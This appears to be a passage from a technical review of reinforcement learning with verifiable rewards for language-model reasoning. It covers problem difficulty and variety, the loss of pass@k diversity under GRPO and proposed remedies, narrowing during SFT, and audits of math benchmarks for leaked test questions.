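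But difficulty alone does not predict which training problems will help. Pattern matching and binary numbers were about equally hard in DELTA, but only practice with patterns prepared the model for HAS. Sun, Hu and colleagues also found no consistent relationship in OMEGA between a model's initial score and its gain from RL. The reasoning also becomes circular if researchers decide that problems were at the edge of the model's ability only after seeing that RL worked. Measuring the base model's success rate in advance avoids this, and Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within several.

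The reward affects more than whether learning starts. Zhang and colleagues tested a mixture of two rewards,

$$R=\alpha R_{\mathrm{out}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\mathrm{pv}},$$

where $R_{\mathrm{out}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\mathrm{pv}}$ is the share of correct intermediate steps. Adding the second term raised single-attempt accuracy on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4 to 5 percent, with a good balance at $\alpha=0.2$. Since their test also required correct steps, some improvement was to be expected. It also matters how a developer uses partial credit. In DELTA, it was useful for getting started, but training on it alone stalled because a program could pass many test cases without solving the problem.

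### Domains that gain from training elsewhere

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) introduced Guru, a collection of RL problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tabular data. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and compared the effects of training in each domain. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved readily even when the training problems came from other domains. The researchers note that all three are common in pretraining data, which suggests that RL can more easily draw out abilities there. Performance on logic, simulation and tabular problems seems to depend more on training in the same domain.

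This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that RL needs some earlier exposure to build on. But a gain in mathematics after training on logic puzzles could also come partly from more readable answers, as in the experiments that trained models on mathematics.

Guru also found that selecting problems by difficulty improved performance within a domain but reduced transfer to other domains, which complicates the advice to train at the edge of competence. Developers may therefore do better with strict selection for a specialist model and a wider range of problems for a general assistant.

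### Does a greater variety of environments help?

*RESYN*, by He, Weir and colleagues (2026), is the most direct test of variety. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write training environments, each with one program that generates problems and another that checks answers. In one environment, the task is to find the path with the lowest total across a grid of numbers. They started with about 100 topics, asked for eight environments on each, and kept the 418 that passed their quality checks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 16,000 problems from these environments.

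| Benchmark | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) | 65.9 | 75.2 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| GSM8K | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8 | 14.0 |

The gains are broad, but the improvement on BBH shrinks from 9.3 points to 2.8 when the prompt includes three solved examples. In that setting, the original model scored 70.4 and the trained one 73.2. The score on BBEH is still low, since always giving the most common answer to each type of question would score 13.1.

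To isolate the effect of variety, the team held the total number of problems at about 16,000 and changed the number of environments:

| Environments | Problems per environment | BBH score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 640 | 71.2 |
| 100 | 160 | 69.9 |
| 400 | 40 | 75.2 |

He and colleagues conclude that variety is one of the main reasons their method works. The score is clearly highest with 400 environments, but it fell slightly between 25 and 100. This drop is larger than the standard error of about 0.5 points, so the choice of environments or chance differences between training runs probably affect the result too. Each row comes from one random selection of environments, so measuring the trend would require several selections of each size.

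BBH is also not fully independent of the training data. The team got some of its training topics by showing a language model one problem from each BBH task. They used only short topic names, such as "date calculation", so they probably did not leak any test answers. But a random set of 400 environments covers far more of these topics than a set of 25, so the benefit may come more from including the right topics than from variety. Repeating the comparison on a benchmark that was not used to choose the topics would help separate these two explanations.

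The quality of the checks also matters. When the language model wrote reference answers by reasoning in text, the BBH score after training was 68.8, compared with 75.2 when it wrote code instead. The choice of method made almost no difference on BBEH.

More varied environments therefore probably help, especially since varying the instructions also helped in the game experiments, but there is no good estimate of how much. The comparison with SynLogic, an earlier set of 35 hand-built tasks, does not provide a reliable one. A model trained on SynLogic scored 66.5 on BBH, but He and colleagues took that figure from the original SynLogic paper, and they found that the paper's BBH scores for the untrained model were too low because of problems reading the model's answers.

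### The limits of generated problems

Generated problems, like the card game, let an experimenter change one thing at a time and produce a fresh set with very little effort. Zhang and colleagues could say that a model had never seen a 15-operation problem, while nobody can say that a released model has never seen the problems in a public benchmark.

That control depends on whether the settings measure what they are supposed to. OMEGA sets the difficulty of a greatest-common-divisor problem by the size of the answer. Its example uses 3450 and 24380, and Euclid's algorithm finds their greatest common divisor, 230, in two divisions. The algorithm needs many more divisions for 6765 and 10946, whose greatest common divisor is 1. The models did score lower at higher levels, so the scale tracks difficulty to some extent, but each level may not add the same amount of reasoning.

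DELTA's programming language is only partly unfamiliar to the models. None had seen it in pretraining, but the prompt explains it in full, and recognizing a sequence of symbols is a standard exercise in computer science. The experiments use small models, from 100 million to 32 billion parameters, so a failure on a transformative problem is not evidence that a much larger model would fail.

Generated problems are probably least realistic in that they specify exactly what to do and have answers that a program can check. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* recommends training agents on multi-step tasks instead of isolated skills, since an agent has to coordinate tool calls whose results depend on one another. This is sensible advice, but the chains in *Select and Improve* and *Composition-RL* specify which result feeds into which step. An agent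 asked to arrange a business trip has to work out the steps itself, and may have to decide that one is unnecessary.

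## Measurements of lost diversity under verifiable rewards

Kirk and colleagues measured lost diversity by comparing the text of repeated answers to one prompt. When a program can check the answers, researchers can instead count how many problems a model solves within a given number of attempts. Models trained with RLVR usually do much better than their base models on a single attempt, but often worse when both get a hundred or more attempts. Researchers disagree about whether this means RLVR teaches nothing new.

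### Pass@k and what an average hides

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Pass@k for a benchmark is the average of this value over all its problems. Since nobody knows $p$, researchers sample $n\geq k$ responses to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

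The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ responses that contain no correct response. With ten responses, two of them correct, there are 252 ways to choose five, and 56 of those contain only wrong answers. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore $1-56/252=0.78$. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the simpler formula gives 0.67. The simpler formula is too low on average, while the estimator above is unbiased.

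Pass@k can fall while average accuracy rises. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each with probability 0.1. After training, the model always solves one and never solves the other. Pass@1 rises from 0.10 to 0.50, but pass@32 falls from about 0.97 to 0.50, and the base model has the higher pass@k from k = 7 onward. The trained model is much better for someone who reads only one answer, but someone who can check 32 answers automatically would usually solve both problems with the base model and only one with the trained model.

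### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known comparison of this kind. For mathematics, they compared the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 (7 to 32 billion parameters) with released versions trained with RLVR. They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on benchmarks such as GSM8K and Minerva, and up to 1,024 on the competition problems in AIME24 and AMC23. They also tested models for programming and for mathematics with images.

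The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, increased. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

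Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly makes correct answers more likely on problems the base model can already solve, and does not enable it to solve new ones. A model fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions did better than its base model at every $k$ they tested, so this limit does not apply to all fine-tuning.

Their most controlled experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. It tested the model on 821 other problems from the same source and on MATH500, which they treat as out-of-distribution. The scores are pass@1 / pass@256:

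| Training steps | Omni-MATH, training | Omni-MATH, held out | MATH500 (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

By step 150, the model had made 82 percent of its eventual pass@1 gain on held-out problems but had lost only 0.8 of the 5.2 points it would lose at pass@256.

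These results are milder than the paper's general claim. The team also compared six RL algorithms, apparently at about step 150, since the GRPO scores match those reported for that step. All six scored slightly above the base model at pass@256 on MATH500, and three matched or slightly exceeded it on the held-out Omni-MATH problems. MATH500 is a poor test for this kind of loss, though, because the base model already solves nearly all of it within 256 attempts. The final drop on MATH500 was four problems.

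Less random sampling explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's sampling temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. The RL-trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

### Lucky guesses

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get any given problem right within 1,024 attempts about 64 percent of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore argues that pass@k at large $k$ can reward guessing on such tests. It proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion $\tau$ of responses are correct. In the two-problem example, the base model covers both problems at $\tau=0.05$ and the trained model covers one. At $\tau=0.2$, the base model covers none and the trained model still covers one. Which model looks better thus depends on $\tau$,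 but $\tau$ is an explicit standard of reliability.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) still uses repeated attempts but counts a response only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO and had an 8-billion-parameter model check each solution several times. They report that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, which inflated its pass@k.

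Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems on which fewer than 5 percent of its answers were correct, and it gave at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The RL-trained model did so for 23 out of 25. On AIME24, the base model gave at least one sound solution to 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model did so for 4 of 6.

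Both findings can be true, because a base model can reach most of its correct answers to a hard problem by bad reasoning and still produce one good solution in a thousand attempts. The manual checks cover few problems, and the automated ones rely on a small model that sometimes accepts flawed solutions. Those errors matter more as the number of attempts grows. Guessing is unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test. Guessing probably exaggerates the base model's lead on competition mathematics without explaining the whole pattern.

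### Longer training

Another reply is that RL needs more time. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) cite ProRL, a 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, among work arguing that long or carefully scaled training can expand what a model solves. In the Omni-MATH run, longer training narrowed what the model solved. But that run used 128 prompts per step, so 450 steps amounted to about 29 passes over the same 2,000 problems.

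Training for more steps on new or harder problems could have a different effect. On DELTA's programming problems, a model that had failed all 128 attempts succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time after hundreds of steps and a change of reward. The disagreement therefore depends at least as much on what the model trains on during the extra steps as on the number of steps.

### Wording, methods and problems solved

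Studies of lost diversity measure at least three different things. The first is diversity of wording, or whether the texts differ. The second is diversity of method, or whether the solutions take different approaches, such as counting the cases directly or subtracting the unwanted cases from the total. The third is the range of problems the model can solve, which is all that pass@k measures.

A model can lose one kind of diversity and keep another. If it can solve a problem by two methods and stops using one, pass@k need not change, because the other method still works. Its answers can also vary in wording while all using the same method, but wording one method in sixteen ways doesn't help when that method fails.

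In a maze experiment, Plyusov and colleagues separated these effects by counting only one sequence of moves as correct for each maze, so the model had no alternative methods to lose. Pass@k at large $k$ still got worse under GRPO, so losing methods on individual problems cannot fully explain lower pass@k. It could still contribute on mathematics, since a method that is unnecessary on one problem may be the only one that works on another.

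### How small groups miss rare solutions

GRPO learns only from the rollouts it samples, so a small group can strengthen a common solution and miss a rare one. Suppose a model answers a problem wrongly half the time, uses a common correct method 48 percent of the time, and uses a rare correct method 2 percent of the time. A typical group of eight contains several wrong answers, several correct answers by the common method, and none by the rare one. The common method gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the rare method becomes less likely, along with the wrong answers.

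In a simplified model of this process by Plyusov and colleagues, one large update raises the common method from 48 to 60 percent, cuts wrong answers from 50 to 38 percent, and lowers the rare method from 2.0 to 1.9 percent. This small loss makes the next group slightly more likely to miss the rare method too. Over many updates, the rare method can nearly disappear.

For a group of $N$ rollouts, a total success probability $\mu$ and a rare method with probability $\tau$, the chance of an update that misses the rare method is

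$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N.$$

The first term is the chance that no rollout uses the rare method. The other two remove the groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong, since those groups produce no update. The table gives the resulting chance for the example above, along with the pass@1 / pass@256 scores that Plyusov and colleagues measured after training Qwen2.5-7B with different group sizes. The OOD tests cover instruction following, logic puzzles and graduate-level science.

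| Rollouts per prompt | Chance of missing the rare method (example) | Mathematics | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | 10.9 / 70.5 | 9.3 / 70.7 |
| 2 | 48% | 36.2 / 75.0 | 18.0 / 67.3 |
| 4 | 81% | 36.4 / 71.1 | 18.7 / 59.7 |
| 8 | 84% | 37.3 / 64.1 | 17.1 / 55.9 |
| 16 | 72% | 38.4 / 67.5 | 17.7 / 55.7 |
| 32 | 52% | 39.2 / 70.1 | 17.7 / 61.7 |

With two rollouts, half the groups in the example are all correct or all incorrect and do not update the model. A group of 32 is more likely to include the rare method. Groups of eight, a common choice, update the model often but often miss the rare method. The measured scores follow the same pattern, although the worst group size would be different for other values of $\mu$ and $\tau$.

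The row for two rollouts also shows that RLVR does not always reduce pass@k on familiar problems. Pass@256 in mathematics rose from 70.5 to 75.0 while pass@1 more than tripled. On the OOD tests, pass@1 roughly doubled and pass@256 fell at every group size.

That OOD loss is hard to interpret because one of the three benchmarks is GPQA-Diamond, whose questions normally have four options. Random guessing would score about 25 at pass@1 and almost 100 at pass@256. After training with eight rollouts, the model scored only 11.3 and 46.2, so unreadable answers or a fixed preference for one option may affect these scores more than reasoning ability does.

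### Giving less weight to problems the model usually solves

F-GRPO, the remedy that Plyusov and colleagues propose, multiplies each advantage by

$$g=(1-X/N)^\gamma,$$

where $X$ is the number of correct rollouts. With eight rollouts and $\gamma=0.5$, a problem that the model solved seven times gets 35 percent of the usual weight, while a problem that it solved once gets 94 percent. In the same setup as the table, this raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3 in mathematics and from 55.9 to 63.3 on the OOD tests. That is about as good as GRPO with 32 rollouts, at a quarter of the sampling cost. Across three models and three RL algorithms, the average gains at pass@256 were 3.9 points in mathematics and 4.1 points OOD. GPT-5.1 also judged the solutions to use more varied strategies on all four benchmarks where the team made this comparison.

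The weighting makes updates smaller overall, and smaller updates alone account for much of the gain in mathematics. GRPO with a reduced learning rate reached 69.2 on mathematics, 1.1 points below F-GRPO. It reached only 57.9 on the OOD tests, so the choice of which problems to weight down seems to matter more there.

Studies disagree on whether a KL penalty improves pass@k at large k. Yue and colleagues found that a small penalty gave similar pass@1 but much lower pass@128. Plyusov and colleagues found that a tuned penalty raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 72.0 in mathematics and from 55.9 to 60.0 out of distribution. The experiments used different training data, and the best penalty strength may depend on that data.

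### Training on problems that are already solved

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from a calculation in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. If a model solves a problem once in eight rollouts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and its chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts is $1-(7/8)^{256}$, which is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256, and it can make the model's other answers less varied. Most updates in ordinary RLVR are overtraining when judged by pass@256.

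They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs. The share of training problems the model solved at least seven times out of eight grew from 16 to 64 percent. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3 to 37.7, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. The useful part of training also came first in the Omni-MATH run.

Yuan and colleagues (2026) use this account to dispute the conclusion that RLVR adds no new ability. They found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems still fell. This is a good objection to judging by the total alone. As with DELTA, though, the base model may already have been able to solve the new problems on rare occasions. A model with a 0.2 percent chance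 of success per attempt fails all 256 attempts 60 percent of the time.

Their intervention is more persuasive. When they updated the model only on problems with no correct rollout, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Standard GRPO doesn't update the model on these problems, so they gave every wrong answer a negative value. This lowered the probability of common mistakes and left more probability for other answers.

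Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), gives each problem a weight according to how much an improvement on it would probably raise pass@16. With eight rollouts, a problem has a weight of 6.0 if the model never solved it, 2.1 after one success, 0.7 after two and 0.2 after three. The method skips problems with four or more successes. The team built it on W-RF, an existing method that gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones, and compared it with simpler changes to W-RF. The scores are again pass@1 / pass@256:

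| Training | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, skipping problems solved 6 or more times in 8 | 73.6 / 96.0 | 37.9 / 77.2 | 35.0 / 80.8 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
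| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

BBG is the only method in the table that matches or exceeds the base model's pass@256 on every benchmark. It leads the simpler changes by 10 points on AIME 2025, which is three problems out of 30, and its advantage on the other benchmarks is modest. Stopping after five epochs recovers much of the lost pass@256 with a quarter of the training, but it lowers pass@1 by 2 to 3 points on the three larger benchmarks. The longer run may still be better for a developer who expects users to read only one answer.

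Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, gives nearly the opposite advice about the hardest problems. If the base model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, a group of eight samples contains no correct answer 92 percent of the time. Updates on other problems change the same parameters, so the model can lose the rare solution before training reinforces it. Zhou therefore excludes from RL the problems that the base model fails in all eight attempts, and uses a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting behavior on them. Over three training runs, this gave better pass@1 and coverage than GRPO.

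BBG concentrates training on almost the same kind of problem that Zhou's penalty protects from training. Both may work because they keep common wrong answers from becoming more likely. Zhou's penalty holds the probability of those answers roughly steady, while BBG lowers it. Nobody appears to have compared the two directly. A comparison would help show whether the harm comes from the updates on easy problems or from the lack of correction on hard ones.

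### Narrowing during SFT

RL is not the only stage that can narrow a model's outputs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics solutions and measured the entropy of its next-token predictions before any RL:

| SFT | Token entropy | MATH500, one attempt | MATH500, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 0.281 | 9.7 | 23.4 |
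| Moderate (2 epochs) | 0.184 | 15.2 | 30.5 |
| Excessive (32 epochs) | 0.024 | 15.8 | 27.0 |

Between moderate and excessive SFT, accuracy on one attempt rose slightly, but accuracy on repeated attempts fell by 3.5 points. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern after long RL. Moderate SFT reduced entropy by a third and improved both scores, so lower entropy is not harmful in itself. The drop in repeated-attempt accuracy came when the model put nearly all its probability on one token at each step.

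Later RL also improved the overtrained model less than the model given moderate SFT, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The overtrained model's gradients were larger, but its parameters moved less and its reward rose less. Similarly, Jin and colleagues found that RL could repair a card-playing model only if SFT had not gone on too long. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues average the overtrained model's parameters with the base model's, then reset the neurons most responsible for its overconfident predictions. They report that this restored the gains from RL and gave better OOD results than starting from moderate SFT.

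The training data can affect output diversity as much as the training method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks diversity across the published checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of models with open training data. Two Olmo 3 lines go through SFT, DPO and RL in the same order but use different data, and the same method had different effects on diversity in each line. Comparing one SFT model with one RL model therefore cannot show how much diversity each method removes in general.

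### Diverse examples before RL

If a narrow starting model limits what RL can reinforce, more varied SFT data should help. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, tested this by choosing two SFT sets of equal size from the same pool of correct solutions. They used simple rules to turn each solution into a list of numbers describing its steps and their order. The "diverse" set contained solutions whose lists were far apart, and the "similar" set contained solutions whose lists were close together. The two models trained on these sets then went through the same RL.

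On generated puzzles, the diverse version of OLMo3-7B led the similar version by 16.9 points at pass@8 on puzzle types that were absent from SFT but included in RL. In total, the diverse model solved 1,133 problems that the similar one missed, and missed 53 that the similar one solved. Based on the reported overlap, the diverse model solved about 2,300 problems and the similar one about 1,220. The diverse model also led on problems harder than any in SFT or RL, which is better evidence of generalization.

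Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on solutions written by either one or five models, then used RL to train it on a separate collection of reasoning tasks. The version with five teachers did better on OMEGA's problems that combine skills, though neither training stage had used OMEGA. Because teachers may also differ in quality, the team repeated the direct selection with one model writing every solution. The diverse set still led by 3.4 to 6.2 points at pass@8 across ten mathematics benchmarks.

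The proposed explanation is that a more varied starting model produces both right and wrong answers on more prompts, which gives GRPO more groups to learn from. The evidence for this is limited. Before RL, the diverse model gave mixed results on 35 of 64 prompts, compared with 30 for the similar model and 33 for the model before SFT. After RL, the diverse models' correct answers also varied 15 to 17 percent more in wording. The rules that describe a solution's steps can also reflect its wording, so the experiments do not fully isolate diversity of method.

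The comparison also makes the benefit look larger than it would be in practice, because few developers would deliberately choose similar solutions. The relative gains after RL were smaller, from 1.2 to 10.8 percent, when the method was compared with random selection and four other selection methods on three public datasets. The method takes little compute, as choosing from about two million solutions took three hours on ordinary processors.

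## Audits of test sets for leaked questions and noise

Most of the mathematics scores so far come from a few public benchmarks. Researchers usually keep the test questions out of their own training data, but the web data used to train the base model may include them. Some benchmarks are also so small that luck can move a score by several points. Either problem can make one training method look better than another when it isn't.

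### Familiar questions in a held-out test

One MATH500 question asks how many integers $n$ greater than 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. The answer is 7, because $n$ must divide 24. A model could get this right without being good at number theory if its training data included any of the following:

| Training data | What the model can do | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A web page with the question and its solution, in the pre-training text | Recall the answer | Give the base model part of the question and see whether it supplies the rest |
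| The same question with a few words changed, in the fine-tuning set | Recall the answer | Search the fine-tuning set for phrases from the test |
| The same question about $3^{36}$, for which the answer is 8 | Apply a rule learned for this one type of question | Keep all versions of a question type on the same side of the split |

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for fine-tuning, includes a typical phrase search. The developers take about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each benchmark question and look for them in every training conversation. They drop any conversation that contains at least half the phrases from any one question.

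Searching the training set for eight-word phrases from test questions finds copies that are almost word for word, but it can miss copies with changed numbers. Suppose a 40-word question has numbers as its 8th, 16th, 24th and 32nd words. A copy with four new numbers shares only one of the question's 33 eight-word phrases, so it would stay in the training set. Replacing every number with the same placeholder before the search would solve this. Finding thoroughly reworded copies requires comparing meaning, for example with sentence embeddings, and having someone read the closest matches.

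Test problems that reuse a training template with new numbers are a fair way to measure in-distribution performance, and many experiments with problem generators use them for this. The results are not evidence of mathematical ability in general.

### Completing a question from its opening

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether benchmark questions had leaked into pre-training data by cutting the questions off after 40, 60 or 80 percent of their text and having models continue them. They measured how often the continuation matched the rest of the question exactly and how often it contained the correct answer. Given the first 40 percent of a question about $2^{24}$, Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the rest and answered 7, while Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question.

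The table shows the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly from the first 60 percent, and the percentage that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly:

| Benchmark | Completed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Completed, Llama-3.1-8B | Answered by Qwen from 60% | Answered by Qwen from the whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 3.8 | 53.6 | 72.2 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 | 43.4 | 53.0 |
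| AIME24 | 20.0 | 0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0 | 2.9 | 14.7 |
| AIME25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

The completion rates are strong evidence of a leak. A model is very unlikely to reproduce the last two-fifths of a contest question word for word unless it has seen the question, and the rate drops to zero on the two benchmarks that appeared after Qwen2.5. The test is less useful when the model is given 80 percent of the question, because contest questions often end in stock phrases. Given that much, Llama completed 10 percent of AIME25 questions, although the exam took place after the model's release.

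The answer test is weaker, and Llama's 2.4 percent on truncated MATH500 questions is a poor baseline. Under the same conditions, the model answered only 1.6 percent of the complete questions correctly, so it would have failed whether or not it had seen the questions before. The instruction-tuned version of Llama is a better comparison. It answered 43.6 percent of the complete questions and 15.0 percent of the truncated ones. Some truncated questions may be guessable, or Llama may have seen a few of them too. On AIME24, however, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 13.3 percent whether it was given 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the text, which is hard to explain without memorization.

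The newer Qwen3 base models show the same signs of leakage. Given the first 60 percent of each question, Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6 percent of MATH500 questions and 33.3 percent of AIME24 questions. The chat version completed only 7.4 percent of the MATH500 questions and none from AIME24, probably because further training had taught it to respond to text instead of continuing it. An audit should therefore test the base model. Prompt format also matters. Adding the official chat template cut Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on truncated MATH500 questions from 53.6 to 20.2 percent.

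These results affect several earlier comparisons. Huan and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both trained Qwen3-14B-Base and tested it on MATH500. Yue and colleagues used MATH500 as an out-of-distribution test for Qwen2.5-7B, which completed 21.2 percent of the benchmark's questions exactly. The questions were not in the RL training set, but the model had probably seen many of them before. Minerva appears to have far fewer leaked questions, so leakage is a less likely explanation for the pass@k losses there. A low completion rate does not rule out leakage, though, because a model may have seen a question without being able to recite it.

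### Gains on freshly generated arithmetic

Wu and colleagues suspected a leak partly because RL with random or wrong rewards had also raised Qwen's MATH500 scores. To test RL without leaked questions, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, combining whole numbers from 0 to 100 with fractions, squares and cubes. They called the set RandomCalculation and trained models on its 5-step and 10-step problems, with 700 problems of each length for training and 300 for validation.

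Exact answers often have many decimal places, so a reward only for exact answers would rarely be positive. The team instead compared the model's answer $a$ with the correct answer $b$:

$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily until its reward exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not exceed its own best of 16. Random and wrong rewards produced no reliable improvement.

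RL can therefore improve calculation on problems that a model cannot have memorized. But a higher reward does not necessarily mean that more answers are exactly right. In one printed example, the correct answer is 8586.00036544592. A model that ignored the complicated middle term would answer 8586 and receive a reward of 0.9998. Even an answer off by 10 would receive about 0.5.

RandomCalculation is also a better test for leaks than for generalization. Every problem has the same introductory sentence, and the program builds longer expressions by joining shorter ones from a shared list, so a training problem and a validation problem can contain the same sub-expression. Holding out some sub-expressions, or training on 5-step problems and testing on 10-step ones, would be a harder test of generalization.

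### How RL changes leaked answers

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Yan, Li and colleagues studied what happens to leaked answers during RL by tracking the perplexity of Qwen2.5-Math-7B over 150 steps of training with incorrect rewards. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is 1 if the model is certain of every token, and 2 if the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

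On MATH500, the model's perplexity on the correct answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text rose. The rewards did not favor correct answers, so the model must already have had some information about them. On LiveMathBench, both perplexities stayed high. For Llama and OLMo, both rose.

This supports the idea that RL can bring out a memorized answer, but it does not show which questions leaked. The researchers treat a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before RL and correctly afterward. Some LiveMathBench answers also went from wrong to right, which they attribute to better-formatted solutions. Some MATH500 answers could have changed for the same reason.

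### Leaks that favor one method

A leak changes the ranking of training methods only if it raises some methods' scores more than others'. It might favor RL over SFT, because RL reinforces responses that the policy already produces and so could bring out a memorized answer that SFT on new text would overwrite. RL would then score higher on a leaked benchmark even if both methods had taught the model equally well. However, the results of a controlled experiment mostly go against this hypothesis.

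In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pre-training four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they added five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and MBPP (a set of short programming tasks) early in this text. By the end of pre-training, the contaminated and clean versions scored about the same. The researchers then applied either SFT or GRPO, using only the benchmarks' official training questions.

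After this training, the contaminated versions led by about 2 to 4 points in most cases. The lead was larger after SFT than after GRPO in all but the smallest model. SFT had brought out the leaked answers instead of overwriting them. An audit of the base model alone can therefore miss a leak that later affects the scores.

The SFT examples had the same layout as the leaked questions and the final test, which may have helped the SFT models reproduce memorized content. GRPO used a different layout, with tags around the reasoning and the answer. The experiment did not include SFT training on long solutions from another model, which might still overwrite what was memorized. The differences are also small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so at 60 percent accuracy the 95 percent confidence interval for a difference between two models is about ±3.7 points.

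After GRPO, the contaminated models also had a smaller lead on GSMPlus and HumanEval, two benchmarks whose questions the researchers had not leaked. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that the models learned something general from the leaked questions during GRPO. GSMPlus is weak evidence for this because its questions are edited versions of GSM8K questions, so the models had in effect seen near-copies. HumanEval is a better test because it is not an edited version of MBPP.

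A leak in the fine-tuning data has a larger effect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, added benchmark questions with solutions from a stronger model to an SFT set. They then ran RL on clean data. The scores are averages over six benchmarks:

| Starting model | SFT data | After SFT | After clean RL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
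| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Clean | 38.4 | 40.5 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | With test questions | 47.2 | 45.6 | −1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Clean | 33.3 | 35.4 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | With test questions | 40.7 | 41.7 | +1.0 |

For Qwen, the leak makes a small benefit from RL look like a small loss, so a researcher who did not know about the leak might conclude that RL had damaged the model. The changes from RL are small enough that chance may contribute, but the leak itself added 8.8 points to the Qwen SFT score and 7.4 to the Llama score.

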